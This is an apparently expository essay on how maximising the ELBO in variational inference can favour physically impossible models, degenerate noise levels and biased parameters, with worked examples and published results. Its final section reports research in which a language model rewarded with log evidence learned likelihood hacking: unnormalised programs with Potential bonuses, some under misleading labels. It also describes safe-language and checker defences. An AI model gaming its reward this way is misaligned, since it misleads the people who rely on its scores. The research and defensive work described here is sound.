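As a small example, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) fits a log-normal q to one unknown in a model of a falling feather, which took 4.68, 6.97 and 9.69 seconds to fall 3, 5 and 7 metres. Maximising the ELBO gives the unknown's logarithm a mean of −1.6873 and a standard deviation of 0.0829, so the median estimate is about 0.185. A log-normal q allows only positive values, so the estimate would be positive whatever the mean and standard deviation were.

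The transformation depends on the model having a stated limit. Kucukelbir and colleagues assume that the posterior has the same support as the prior, which they call a benign assumption that holds for most models in machine learning. The assumption fails if the prior covers all real numbers and only the likelihood rules out the negative ones. A user of Pyro, another modelling language, seems to have made this mistake in a forum thread, *UserWarning*. The user gave the standard deviation of the noise a normal prior in a model that predicted mass from height, and the software reported that the loss was "not a number". Someone replied with advice to use a distribution that covers only positive values, such as the log-normal. The software gave a warning because a normal distribution with a negative standard deviation is undefined, but a negative concentration in y = c + noise would have produced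 no warning.

Even an infinite penalty can be hard to see, because software usually estimates the ELBO from random samples of q. Suppose the prior excludes negative values and q is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About 0.13 percent of q lies below zero, so the true ELBO is minus infinity. But 98.7 percent of estimates from ten samples will contain no negative value and will look like ordinary finite scores. A long run would almost certainly draw a negative value, since 1,000 such estimates would include 13 or 14 of them on average.

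### A negative concentration

In a constructed example, a chemist measures a concentration three times. After background subtraction, the readings are −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the prior for the concentration is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Noise can push the reading for a small positive concentration below zero, but the concentration itself cannot be negative.

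When the prior and the noise are both normal, the posterior is also normal, and its precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the readings. Each reading contributes 1 and the prior 0.01, for a total of 3.01. The posterior mean is the sum of the readings divided by this total, −3/3.01 = −0.997, and the standard deviation is 1/√3.01 = 0.576. Zero is 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so 95.8 percent of the posterior probability is on negative concentrations, which are physically impossible.

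The evidence also has an exact formula here:

log p(y) = −(3/2) log 2π − ½ log 301 − ½(3.08 − 900/301).

Here 301 is 1 plus three times the prior variance of 100, 3.08 is the sum of the squared readings, and 900 is the prior variance times the square of the readings' sum. The three terms add up to −2.7568 − 2.8536 − 0.0450 = −5.655 nats. If q can be any normal distribution, it can match the posterior exactly, so the highest ELBO is also −5.655. The second form of the ELBO gives the same value when the divergence from the prior, 2.360, is subtracted from the expected fit, −3.295.

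Now suppose the chemist restricts the prior to non-negative values. This removes half of the old prior, so the density of the remaining half doubles. The new evidence is

2 × p(y) × P(c ≥ 0 | y) = 2 × 0.0419 × p(y) ≈ 0.084 × p(y),

where P(c ≥ 0 | y) is the share of the old posterior that lies at or above zero. The logarithm of 0.084 is −2.48, so adding the constraint costs 2.48 nats.

| | Prior allows all values | Prior allows only c ≥ 0 |
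|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | −0.997 | 0.234 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.576 | 0.209 |
| Expected fit (nats) | −3.295 | −5.148 |
| Divergence from prior (nats) | 2.360 | 2.987 |
| Highest possible ELBO (nats) | −5.655 | −8.135 |

The restricted model reaches −8.135 only if q can be a normal distribution cut off at zero. A log-normal q would score slightly lower, and a normal q would score minus infinity because it always has some density below zero.

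Most of the loss, 1.85 of the 2.48 nats, comes from the poorer fit. Lowering the limit from zero initially raises the best score at a rate of about 3.6 nats per unit of concentration, and moving it to −0.1 raises the score by 0.35. If the readings had averaged 2 instead of −1, the restriction would have raised the score by 0.69 nats, because the prior would no longer have put half its probability on values that the data rule out. The ELBO therefore has no general bias against physical constraints, and this one binds only because the readings are too low.

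A prior that makes negative values unlikely but possible acts only as a penalty. Suppose the prior gives negative values a total probability of 1 percent and otherwise keeps the same shape. Three readings raise that probability to 19 percent, and thirty readings averaging −1 would make the posterior almost entirely negative.

*A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) describes picking the model with the highest ELBO as a "crude but inexpensive" criterion. Blei and colleagues say that this sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification, since the ELBO is only a bound, and a model can have a lower ELBO just because its q is a poor approximation. That objection doesn't apply to the concentration example, where both ELBOs equal the log evidence and the evidence favours the impossible model by a factor of about 12. A chemist would rule out that model by giving it a prior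 probability of zero, but neither ELBO includes a term for the model's prior probability.

### Why a better optimiser cannot help

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that the best possible q has an ELBO equal to the log evidence. This happens when the divergence in the identity above is zero, which makes q the model's posterior. For the unrestricted model, that posterior has a mean of −0.997. A q with the same standard deviation but centred on zero has an ELBO of −7.150, so an optimiser that starts there gains 1.495 nats by moving q to the impossible mean.

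A more flexible family for q would not help either, because the normal family already contains the exact posterior. In other problems, it could improve the approximation. *Indirect Variational Inference* (2026), a paper on how people's earnings change over time, warns that the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood may be substantial if q has to be normal. Closing that gap brings q closer to the model's posterior, but it does not add a constraint that the model lacks. Variational inference also tends to make q too narrow, but not in this example, where q is exact.

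Making q more flexible can even make the answer unphysical. Suppose the chemist leaves the prior unrestricted and restricts only q to non-negative values. The best q then has the mean of 0.234 shown in the table, which is physically possible, but its ELBO is −8.828, 3.17 nats below the log evidence. To someone who doesn't know why q is restricted, this gap looks like the result of a poor approximation. The standard remedy is a more flexible q, which would remove the only restriction keeping the answer physical.

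More data from the same instrument strengthens the preference for the impossible model. With thirty readings instead of three, still averaging −1, the non-negative prior lowers the bound by about 17 nats. The posterior narrows around −1 because the model treats the background error as information about the concentration.

For the same reason, a test on held-out data can miss the fault. Suppose the true concentration is 0.5 and the analysis subtracts 1.5 too much from every reading, including the held-out ones. A typical held-out reading is then −1.0. The log probability density of that reading, averaged over the posterior, is −1.06 under the unrestricted model and −1.67 under the restricted one, so the impossible model scores 0.60 nats per reading higher. With the correct background, a typical reading would be 0.5, the log densities would be −1.90 and −0.98, and the ranking would reverse.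 A held-out test detects errors that differ between the training and test data, but the background error is the same in both.

With the constraint, the model's estimate of 0.234 is physically possible but still less than half the true value in this scenario, because the model has no term for an error in the background. A negative estimate at least gives the chemist a reason to check the background.

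### Has an agent scored by an ELBO done this?

Eight searches of arXiv and the wider web found no documented case of an autonomous agent scored by an ELBO returning a physically impossible solution. The searches did not cover news reports, and an analyst who noticed a negative concentration would probably correct the model without publishing the mistake, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that this never happens.

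In the closest published case, *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write statistical programs and rewarded it with an estimate of the log evidence, rather than a lower bound on it. The language model learned to inflate the reward by writing programs that were not valid probability models. The fault here is different, because the unrestricted concentration model is a valid probability model and its high score is correctly calculated.

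Estimating the evidence directly instead of using the ELBO would not change the ranking in the concentration example, since the two scores are equal there. The same problem could therefore affect systems that do not use an ELBO. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a user describes a problem in plain language, including anything they know about it, and a language model writes several candidate models in Stan, each with its own evidence. If the description did not mention the sign of a concentration, the language model might write either of the chemist's models. A system that gave both equal prior probability and weighted them by evidence would give the impossible one 92 percent of the weight.

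Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, describe a more active search, in which a language model repeatedly proposes and revises scientific models and the algorithm weights them by likelihood-based criteria. They report that it found models with interpretable mechanisms for real scientific systems. A search of this kind could remove a binding constraint in a single revision and give the revised model a higher weight as a result, though their work is not an example of this failure.

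Language models sometimes propose physically invalid models when nothing checks them. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) uses one agent to write equations for how a material responds to deformation and a second agent to inspect them. Without the inspector, Claude Opus 4.7 produced physically invalid models in roughly one of ten proposals. The paper does not describe scoring proposals with an ELBO, so this figure does not measure how often an ELBO would select an invalid model.

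## How maximising the bound distorts noise levels and physical parameters

In the concentration example, the chemist already knew how noisy the instrument was. Often nobody knows, and the optimiser then adjusts the noise level to raise the ELBO, along with physical constants such as a stiffness or a rate of diffusion. These adjustable quantities are the model's parameters, θ. The concentration had a prior and ended up with a distribution, but a parameter usually has no prior and ends up with a single best value. The identity behind the ELBO holds for every value of θ:

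ELBO(θ, q) = log p(y; θ) − KL(q ‖ p(c | y; θ)).

Maximising over θ as well as q can go wrong in three ways. First, the log evidence may have no maximum, so the bound keeps rising as the noise level shrinks towards zero, which no real instrument can reach. Second, the divergence may be smaller at some parameter values than at others, which pulls the estimate away from the value that the data support best. Third, the model may combine a physical equation with a neural network so flexible that the two together fit the data whatever value the equation's parameter takes. The second and third problems usually give an estimate that is physically possible but wrong.

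### Noise that shrinks towards zero

Suppose two thermometers in a room gave four readings (19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees), and nobody recorded which reading came from which thermometer. A modeller might use a Gaussian mixture, which assumes each reading came from one of several normal distributions, called components. Each thermometer is a component with its own mean and standard deviation, and the two are equally likely to have produced any reading.

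If the two components are identical, the best fit has a mean of 20.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and the log-likelihood of the four readings is −6.12 nats. If instead one component has a mean of 20.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other is centred exactly on the reading of 22, the log-likelihood rises as the second component narrows.

| Standard deviation of the narrow component (degrees) | Log-likelihood of the four readings (nats) |
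|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.49 |
| 0.01 | −3.21 |
| 0.001 | −0.92 |
| 0.0001 | 1.39 |

The height of a normal density at its centre is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. Each tenfold narrowing therefore multiplies the narrow component's density at 22 by ten, which adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to its log density there, and this gain can be repeated without limit. The log densities of the other three readings barely fall because the broad component still covers them. Without the broad component, a single normal distribution centred on 22 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would lose 700 nats on those three readings.

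The ELBO rises in the same way. The hidden quantity is which thermometer took each reading, and a simple q can match its posterior exactly, so the ELBO equals the log-likelihood.

The objective omits the constraint that an instrument's noise is never zero. In the beam example, the shadow price of the limit fell to zero at 3 tonnes, and the optimiser stopped there. Here the shadow price rises as the violation grows, from about 10 nats per degree at a standard deviation of 0.1 to about 1,000 at 0.001, so nothing in the objective stops the optimiser from shrinking the noise further.

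The runaway score also depends on treating the readings as exact numbers. If the thermometers round to the nearest degree, the modeller could instead score a reading of 22 by the probability that the measurement falls between 21.5 and 22.5. No probability exceeds 1, so the total log-likelihood could not exceed zero.

### The same fault in deep models

Statisticians have long known that the log-likelihood of a mixture model can grow without limit. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that this problem also affects the models inside variational autoencoders. Such a model draws a hidden code z from a prior and feeds it to a neural network called the decoder, which returns the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the data. If z is continuous with a mean of zero and nothing keeps the covariance above a minimum, the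 log-likelihood has no upper limit, even if the decoder has only one hidden unit.

The proof builds a decoder that does what the two thermometers did. Its mean is always the same data point, whatever the code. Its variance is

exp(α tanh(α w·z) − α),

where w is a fixed direction and α is a number that the optimiser can increase. If w·z is positive, the tanh is close to 1 and the variance is close to 1, so these codes act as the broad component. If w·z is negative, the tanh is close to −1 and the variance is close to exp(−2α), so these codes act as the narrow one. As α grows, the density at the chosen data point grows without limit, while the density at every other point stays above a fixed positive value. For data with p measured values per item, each tenfold narrowing adds about 2.3p nats, so the incentive is much stronger for an image than for a single temperature.

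The models that reach these scores are useless. Mattei and Frellsen show that each one generates data in a symmetric cloud around a single training example. They link this behaviour to mode collapse, a generative model's tendency to produce little variety.

The theorem concerns the exact likelihood, so the ELBO could in principle stay finite if q became a poor enough approximation. To test this, Mattei and Frellsen trained two models on a set of face images, one with no constraint and one with a minimum variance of 1/16. The unconstrained model's ELBO appeared to diverge, while the model did worse and worse on new images. This fault shows up in a held-out test, unlike the background error in the concentration example, because a likelihood spike at one training image does not raise the likelihood of a new one.

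The remedy is a variance floor. If the variance in every direction is at least ξ, the log-likelihood of n items with p values each cannot exceed −np log √(2πξ). With ξ = 1/16, the limit is about 0.47 nats per value. Mattei and Frellsen note that adding a constant to the decoder's variances imposes the floor. Models with yes-or-no outputs do not need a floor, since their likelihood is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

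A floor makes the score finite, but it may not remove the incentive to overfit. If the thermometers' standard deviation can't fall below 0.1, centring one of them on 22 still scores −5.49, which is higher than the sensible fit's −6.12. With a floor of 0.5, the same arrangement scores −6.71, which is lower than the sensible fit. The floor should therefore be close to the instrument's real noise, which the modeller has to learn from a calibration or a data sheet. In the test on faces, stopping the training when the ELBO reached a separately calculated upper limit worked better than a floor.

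### Estimates pulled towards a tighter bound

An estimate can also be wrong when the likelihood has a sensible maximum. If the family for q is too simple to match the posterior, the divergence between them usually changes with θ. An optimiser can then raise the ELBO by moving θ to a value where q fits the posterior better, even if that value explains the data less well. Turner and Sahani made this argument in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models* (2011) and derived such biases analytically for simple time-series models.

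A constructed example shows how large the bias can be. A factory weighs parts in pairs. The two parts in a pair differ from their nominal weights by a and b grams, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scale reports a + b plus noise of variance s. The true value of s is 0.1, so over many pairs the readings have a variance of 2.1. The log evidence is highest when 2 + s equals 2.1, so maximising it recovers the true value of s.

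Now suppose that q treats a and b as independent, a common simplification called the mean-field approximation. Before the weighing they are independent, but afterwards they are not. If the pair is one gram overweight and the first part accounts for all of it, the second must be close to nominal. With s = 0.1, the correlation between a and b in the true posterior is −0.91. A noisier scale says less about the sum, which makes the correlation weaker and the mean-field approximation better. The divergence for each reading is

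KL = ½ log[(1 + s)² / (s(2 + s))],

which becomes infinite as s approaches zero and vanishes as s grows. The ELBO is highest at s = 1.71.

| Per reading, in nats | s = 0.1 (true value) | s = 1.71 (highest ELBO) |
|---|---|---|
| Log evidence | −1.79 | −1.86 |
| Divergence of q from the posterior | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| ELBO | −2.67 | −1.93 |

Moving to the wrong value lowers the evidence by 0.07 nats and the divergence by 0.80 nats (before rounding), so the bound rises. The estimated standard deviation of the scale is then 1.31 grams instead of 0.32. A scale could be that noisy, so no physical limit would exclude the estimate. But the estimate conflicts with the data, because it implies a variance of 3.71 for the readings.

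The same effect can distort a physical constant. Suppose the factory knows that s is 0.1 but not how strongly the scale responds to weight. A reading is then k(a + b) plus noise, where the true k is 1. The evidence is again highest at the true value, but the ELBO is highest at k = 0.72 because a less sensitive scale also weakens the correlation that q cannot represent.

More readings would not reduce either error. Each reading has its own a and b, so the total divergence grows as fast as the total evidence. If q allowed a and b to be correlated, however, the divergence would be zero for every s, and the ELBO would be highest at 0.1. In the concentration example, by contrast, q was already exact and the error came from the model.

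Improving q may not reduce the bias if q is still inexact, because the bias depends on how steeply the divergence changes with the parameter s, not on how large it is. A divergence of 5 nats for every s would cause no bias, while a smaller one that changed quickly with s could cause a lot. This helps to explain why Turner and Sahani found that a simpler approximation sometimes gives less biased parameters than a more elaborate one.

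### Networks that take over from the physics

Scientists often know part of the physics of a system. They may know how gravity acts on a pendulum, for example, but not the friction in its bearing. A hybrid model uses an equation for the known part and a neural network for the rest. Koune and Cicirello (2025), in *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder*, write the simplest version as

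x = f(z_x) + g(z_c, z_y) + noise,

where f is the physical equation, z_x holds its unknown parameters, g is the network, and z_c and z_y are hidden variables without a physical meaning of their own.

The data constrain only the sum of f and g. Suppose a spring stretches by 6 millimetres, of which a known law explains 5 and an unknown effect explains 1. With the right stiffness, the equation predicts 5 and the network adds 1. With half that stiffness, the equation predicts 10 and the network subtracts 4, which fits the data equally well. The divergence term of the ELBO penalises the hidden variables for departing from their priors, but the network's weights usually have no prior, so a correction stored in the weights is not penalised. Computing the log evidence exactly would not help, since the likelihood depends only on the sum.

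In *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) measured how badly this can distort a parameter. They used two simulated data sets, whose true parameters they knew, and two real ones.

The first simulation was a pendulum with friction and an external driving force. The model's equation contained only gravity and one unknown parameter, ω, which sets how fast the pendulum swings. The network had to account for the friction and the driving force. The second simulation followed a substance, such as heat, that spread along a line and drifted in one direction. The equation described the spreading, with an unknown diffusion coefficient, and the network had to account for the drift. Each simulation provided 1,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences.

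Takeishi and Kalousis added two kinds of penalty, called regularisers, to the ELBO. The first penalises differences between the full model's predictions and those of a reduced version in which a simple fixed function replaces the network. This discourages the network from contributing more than necessary. The second kind trains the encoder, which estimates the hidden variables from the data, to recover the physical parameter values used to simulate data from the equation alone. Real data contain effects that the equation lacks, so a further penalty trains the first stage of the encoder to convert each real sequence into what the equation alone would have produced.

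The table gives mean absolute errors on the test data, averaged over 20 runs. The last row shows the error from always guessing the middle of the range the true values came from, and is not from the paper.

| Model | Pendulum: fit | Pendulum: ω | Diffusion: fit | Diffusion: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.438 | – | 0.0396 | – |
| Equation only | 1.55 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.0103 |
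| Hybrid, plain ELBO | 0.370 | 1.04 | 0.0404 | 0.258 |
| Hybrid, with regularisers | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.0437 | 0.0095 |
| Constant guess | – | 0.59 | – | 0.0225 |

With the plain ELBO, the hybrid model's parameter estimates were less accurate than a constant guess. The average error in the diffusion coefficient was 0.258, although the true values ranged only from 0.01 to 0.1. The estimates were still physically possible because the encoder's last layer forced them to be positive, which is the only hard limit on a diffusion coefficient, but this constraint did not make them accurate.

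The problem was hard to detect from the quality of the fit. The two hybrids fitted the pendulum about equally well, and the plain one fitted the diffusion data slightly better. But when Takeishi and Kalousis ran the diffusion models beyond the period covered by the training data, only the regularised hybrid made adequate predictions in the example they show.

The equation alone recovered both parameters about as accurately as the regularised hybrid, and far more accurately than the plain hybrid. Adding the network improved the fit to the pendulum about fourfold but did not improve the estimate of ω. This suggests that the regularisers mainly prevent the network from making the parameter estimates worse. Someone who wants only the parameters might do as well without a network, at least when the equation covers as much of the physics as it did here.

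Removing the penalties one at a time shows that no single penalty is enough in general. For the pendulum, removing the penalty on the network raised the error in ω from 0.229 to 0.889, while removing either of the encoder penalties changed it little. For diffusion, removing any one of the three left the error between 0.044 and 0.199, worse than a constant guess.

The regularisers also add information that the plain ELBO lacks. To train the encoder, Takeishi and Kalousis simulated pendulums with ω between 0.392 and 3.53, while the true range was 0.785 to 3.14. The encoder was therefore trained on roughly the right range of values, and a scientist with a vaguer idea of that range might gain less from the regularisers.

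The parameters could not be tested in the same way on the real data sets, galaxy images and recordings of people walking, because nobody knew the true values. For the walking data, the model fed the solution of a mechanical equation into a network that produced the joint angles. Without the penalty, the solution was almost meaningless and the network accounted for most of the fit. Adding the penalty made the solution itself resemble the data, so the network changed it only slightly. The average error fell only from 0.273 to 0.259, even though the equation's contribution changed greatly.

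### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Koune and Cicirello limit the information available to the network instead of penalising its output. They apply this to monitoring structures such as beams and bridges, where temperature and damage affect the measurements but do not appear in the physical equation. In one simulation, 32 sensors measured the deflection of a beam under a load. The equation included the load's position, yet after ordinary training the network accounted for most of the effect of moving the load. The hidden variables meant for temperature had come to encode the load's position.

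Koune and Cicirello's remedy, adversarial training, changes the gradients used to update the model. Normally, the gradient from the network g trains the encoder to pass on anything useful for reconstructing the measurements. They reverse this gradient and scale it down, to 1/256 of its size for the beam, so that the encoder learns to remove such information from z_c and z_y. Two further tasks, predicting the temperature and the damage from these variables, make the encoder keep the information relevant to those predictions. After this training, the temperature variables no longer changed with the load's position, and the network added only a constant shape to the predicted deflection.

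The method needs temperature and damage measurements for training, which Takeishi and Kalousis did not require. It also creates the opposite problem, because restricting the network makes the physical parameters absorb some of the effects of temperature and damage. Koune and Cicirello warn that the estimates may not be close to the true values. In the beam example, the estimated material stiffness may partly reflect a damaged support. The parameter once again affects the prediction according to the equation, but its value can still be wrong. Stronger reversal also tends to prevent the model from learning real interactions, such as damage having a larger effect when the load is near the damaged end.

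A more drastic solution is to leave the network out of the decoder. Fiorio, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Guided Variational Model for Unsupervised Sound Source Tracking*, estimate the direction of a sound from an array of microphones. An encoder network proposes a direction, and the decoder calculates how much earlier the sound should reach one microphone than another:

delay = (v_i − v_j)·z / c,

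where v_i and v_j are the positions of the two microphones, z is a vector of length 1 that points towards the source, and c is the speed of sound. The decoder has no network that could compensate for a wrong direction, so an error in z worsens the score. The distribution chosen for q covers only vectors of length 1, which means that every estimate is at least a possible direction.

The decoder's only trainable parameter is the width of the distribution it predicts around each delay. In the thermometer example, an unconstrained width made the score grow without limit. Here the score has an upper limit, because the decoder divides the delays into a fixed set of intervals and gives each one a probability.

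Fiorio and colleagues trained the model on simulated sound without using the true directions, then tested it on real recordings from 12 microphones. Its root-mean-square error was 8.8 degrees, compared with 16.7 for a classical method and 6.1 and 4.7 for two networks trained on the true directions. When the microphone positions varied during training, the model's error was 8.2 degrees, compared with 11.6 and 7.6 for the two networks. None of the other methods was a hybrid, so the results do not show how much a network in the decoder would have distorted the estimates.

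A purely physical decoder can be only as accurate as its equation. The equation-only pendulum model fitted the data poorly because it could not represent the friction or the driving force. The sound model omits echoes, which add false delays to the recordings. When the simulated rooms became moderately reverberant, q spread over a wider range of directions, so the missing physics showed up as greater uncertainty. A flexible network might have hidden the omission by fitting the echoes.

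## Programs that inflate their own likelihood

In the cases so far, a person wrote the formula for the score, and the optimiser could change only its inputs. A language model that writes statistical programs can also change the formula. Karwowski and colleagues rewarded such a model with the log evidence that its own programs reported. That number should be the log of a probability, but the programming language doesn't guarantee that it is, and the model soon wrote programs whose reported values implied probabilities far greater than 1.

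A probabilistic program builds its score from a few kinds of instruction. A sampling instruction draws an unknown quantity from its prior. An observing instruction adds the log probability of a data point to a running total, and a scoring instruction adds any number the programmer chooses to the same total. PyMC, the Python library in the main experiment, provides scoring through a function named Potential. Stan has an equivalent, and Karwowski and colleagues list comparable features in six other languages. Scoring instructions have legitimate uses, such as writing a prior that the library does not offer.

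### When the probabilities do not sum to one

Let Z(y) be the probability that a program reports for a dataset y. If the program describes a real statistical model, the values of Z(y) for all the datasets that could have occurred sum to 1. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as a failure of this condition, so that

M = ∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1

for at least one setting of the program's other inputs. For coin flips, the integral is a sum.

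Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes. A model of a fair coin that meets the condition gives each outcome a probability of 1/8, so its score is log(1/8), or −2.08 nats, however the coin lands. The table compares this model with four programs that start from the same fair coin but break the condition in different ways.

| What the program does | Value for each outcome | Total, M | Score (nats) |
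|---|---|---|---|
| Observes each flip once | 1/8 | 1 | −2.08 |
| Adds a bonus of 10 nats | 2,753 | 22,026 | 7.92 |
| Adds each flip's distribution to itself | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Reads each flip before predicting it | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Observes each flip twice | 1/64 | 1/8 | −4.16 |

The bonus needs a single scoring instruction. It multiplies every value by e¹⁰, and the program predicts the coin no better than before.

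If a program adds a fair coin's distribution to itself, heads and tails each get a "probability" of ½ + ½ = 1, for a total of 2. A weighted average of two distributions would be valid because the weights sum to 1.

A program can also look up how a flip landed and then predict that result with certainty. One of the trained programs calculated the coin's bias from the data with a formula that mathematically equals 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each of the eight possible outcomes then gets a probability of 1, although only one of them can happen. This exploit never scores above zero, and a normalised program could also score zero if it gave a probability of 1 to a single outcome and that outcome occurred. So although a positive score on coin flips shows that a program is not normalised, a score of zero or less does not rule this out.

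Dividing Z(y) by M gives a proper distribution, q(y), which splits the score into two parts:

log Z(y) = log q(y) + log M.

The first part of the score measures how well the program predicts the data, and the second, log M, doesn't depend on the data. M = 1 is an omitted constraint, since neither the reward nor Python enforces it. Its shadow price never falls, because each extra nat of log M adds one nat to the score however large M already is. Better prediction can add much less. In the experiment, the coin's bias was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a program written without seeing the flips could average at most −1.94 nats, only 0.14 better than the fair coin.

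### When counting the data twice pays

Observing a data point twice squares its probability. The probability of a coin flip never exceeds 1, so squaring it cannot raise the score.

Continuous measurements are scored by probability density, which can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its centre, so counting a reading there twice adds 1.38 nats to the score. Double counting raises the score where the density is above 1 and lowers it where the density is below 1, so the effect depends on the units. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres and the programmer switches to centimetres, the density at the centre falls to 0.04, and counting the reading twice subtracts 3.22 nats.

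Counting the data twice can also leave a program's score unchanged. One program in Karwowski and colleagues' catalogue observed the data once as coin flips and again as draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. That distribution has a density of 1 at both 0 and 1, so the second observation added nothing. The program's high reward came from a separate scoring instruction.

### What the training runs found

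Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, with a method that generates a group of programs for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each prompt had its own three coin flips. The reward was the log evidence, estimated from 500 random samples and capped at 20 nats. The instructions listed Potential among the functions the model could use, so the model had to discover only the loophole's effect on the reward, not its location.

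The two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs a step. Unnormalised programs had appeared by step 5 in both.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with positive reward | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| Programs using Potential | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs at the 20-nat cap | 5 | 12 |

Some of the exploits have labels that seem to disguise them. In one program, a term labelled "regularisation" added about 138 nats when the coin's bias was close to one half, and another program had a similar bonus labelled "bias_prior". But programmers also use the Potential function for legitimate regularisation, so the model may only have reproduced its usual label.

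The shares of positive rewards are small and do not show that training made likelihood hacking common. One exploit earned 7.62 nats at step 0, presumably before training had changed the model. Karwowski and colleagues sampled 1,400 programs from seven untrained models and flagged 0.79 percent of them as exploits. That is higher than either run's share of positive rewards, but the comparison means little because the untrained models did not include Qwen3-4B and the flags came from a different test. Their abstract in the conference proceedings states that training drove violations well above the untrained baseline. The latest version of the paper drops this claim and says only that exploits appeared in both runs within the first few steps.

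The count of positive rewards is an imperfect measure of hacking. It misses programs that read the data first and programs whose bonus is too small to make the reward positive. One program added log 4, or 1.39 nats, and still scored −0.51. The count may also include programs that did not hack, because the reward was an estimate and a positive value could have been a numerical error. A later audit of 108 programs with positive reward, including two from the runs' unfinished last steps, found evidence of hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22.

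Even so, a fraction of a percent is enough to mislead a search that keeps only the best program. Each step of the first run produced about 600 valid programs. If the positive rewards had been spread evenly, the highest-scoring program would have had a positive reward in about 89 percent of steps in the first run and about 78 percent in the second. The training method instead learns from every program in a group, and a group with no exploit does not reward the model for writing one. This may be why hacking stayed rare for the 29 steps.

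### Held-out data did not help

In a second experiment, Karwowski and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write Stan programs that fitted a line to data. They rewarded each program for its predictions of held-out points. The average reward was −2.86, but one program scored 1,841.57. It added up the squared distances between the line and the points instead of observing the data, so its score rose as the line got farther from the points. Holding out data did not prevent this, because the program also calculated the score for the held-out points.

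This run is weaker evidence of discovery than the coin runs. One of its prompts included an example that scored the data twice and described unnormalised terms as a "compact high-score pattern", and a program later in the run closely resembles that example. The model also did not converge on hacking. The share of groups that contained a hack seemed to rise, but the confidence interval for the trend includes zero. The programs became so repetitive that only around 5 percent were unique, and most of the repeated ones were correct.

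### Systems that select programs without training

A system can be exposed to this problem even if it never trains its language model. *Large Language Bayes*, for example, weights candidate programs by their evidence. If two programs fit the data equally well and one contains a bonus of 10 nats, it gets 22,026 times the other's weight. At the untrained rate of 0.79 percent, a pool of 100 candidates would contain at least one flagged program about 55 percent of the time, though not every flagged program would have a higher score.

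*REFINESTAT* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) chooses between programs in another way. It uses small language models to write PyMC programs and rewrites any statement that names a distribution or parameter PyMC does not have. It then runs seven checks, mostly on whether the sampling worked, and requires a program to pass at least five. Among those that pass, it keeps the one with the best leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model predicts a data point when fitted to all the others. Kanda and colleagues report results comparable to those of BoxLM, an earlier system that used two copies of GPT-4, one to propose programs and one to refine them.

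The leave-one-out score removes the simplest exploit, a constant bonus. The score averages the probability of each data point over the posterior, and the bonus multiplies every part of the posterior by the same factor, which cancels. But a program that reads the data before predicting them would still get a perfect score, because it gives every point a probability of 1.

### A language without the loophole

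Karwowski and colleagues' solution is to restrict the language, so that no program the model can write is unnormalised. This makes normalisation a hard constraint. They define a small safe language with three rules:

1. A program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. After that, the program can use the value freely.
2. A program cannot contain scoring instructions.
3. A program cannot add distributions together, although it can mix them with weights that sum to 1.

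The rule on data points excludes double counting and reading ahead, but it still lets a program predict the second flip from the first. For example, a program might give the first flip an even chance of heads and each later flip a 90 percent chance of repeating the one before. It would then give three heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Whatever the earlier flips were, the probabilities for the next flip sum to 1. Summing over the third flip therefore leaves the probabilities of the first two, and summing over the second and then the first gives a total of 1 for all eight sequences.

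The theorem extends this argument to every program in the safe language. Such a program gives the data a probability of

q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁) × q(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …,

with one factor for each data point. Every factor is a proper distribution, and no other instruction can change the product. The proof works through the language one construct at a time and shows that combining normalised parts always gives a normalised whole. With M fixed at 1, the only way to raise the expected score on new data is to bring q closer to the distribution that the data came from.

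One could instead calculate M for each program and subtract log M from its score. This is easy for three flips, but the number of outcomes to sum over doubles with each extra flip. Checking a program's text against the three rules doesn't require this sum.

Real languages have more loopholes than the small language in the theorem. SafePyMC, a checker that inspects a PyMC model before it runs, rejects models that contain scoring terms or custom densities, or that do not tie their observations to the supplied data. It rejected 20 selected exploits and accepted one honest program. In a larger test of 37,339 valid programs, it rejected all 116 with positive reward. One accepted program is too little evidence to show how often the checker rejects honest work. No such checker can be complete, because Python code can alter a model while it runs.

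SafeStan, a modified Stan compiler, follows the theorem more closely because Stan gives programs less freedom. Karwowski and colleagues translated the model's PyMC programs into Stan and used SafeStan on them during 12 steps of training. Translation failed for 5.2 percent of the 4,800 programs. A simple pattern check flagged seven of the rest, and the compiler flagged one more, which chose between two formulas based on the data. In a separate run of 9,600 programs, GPT-5.2 served as a judge and flagged five.

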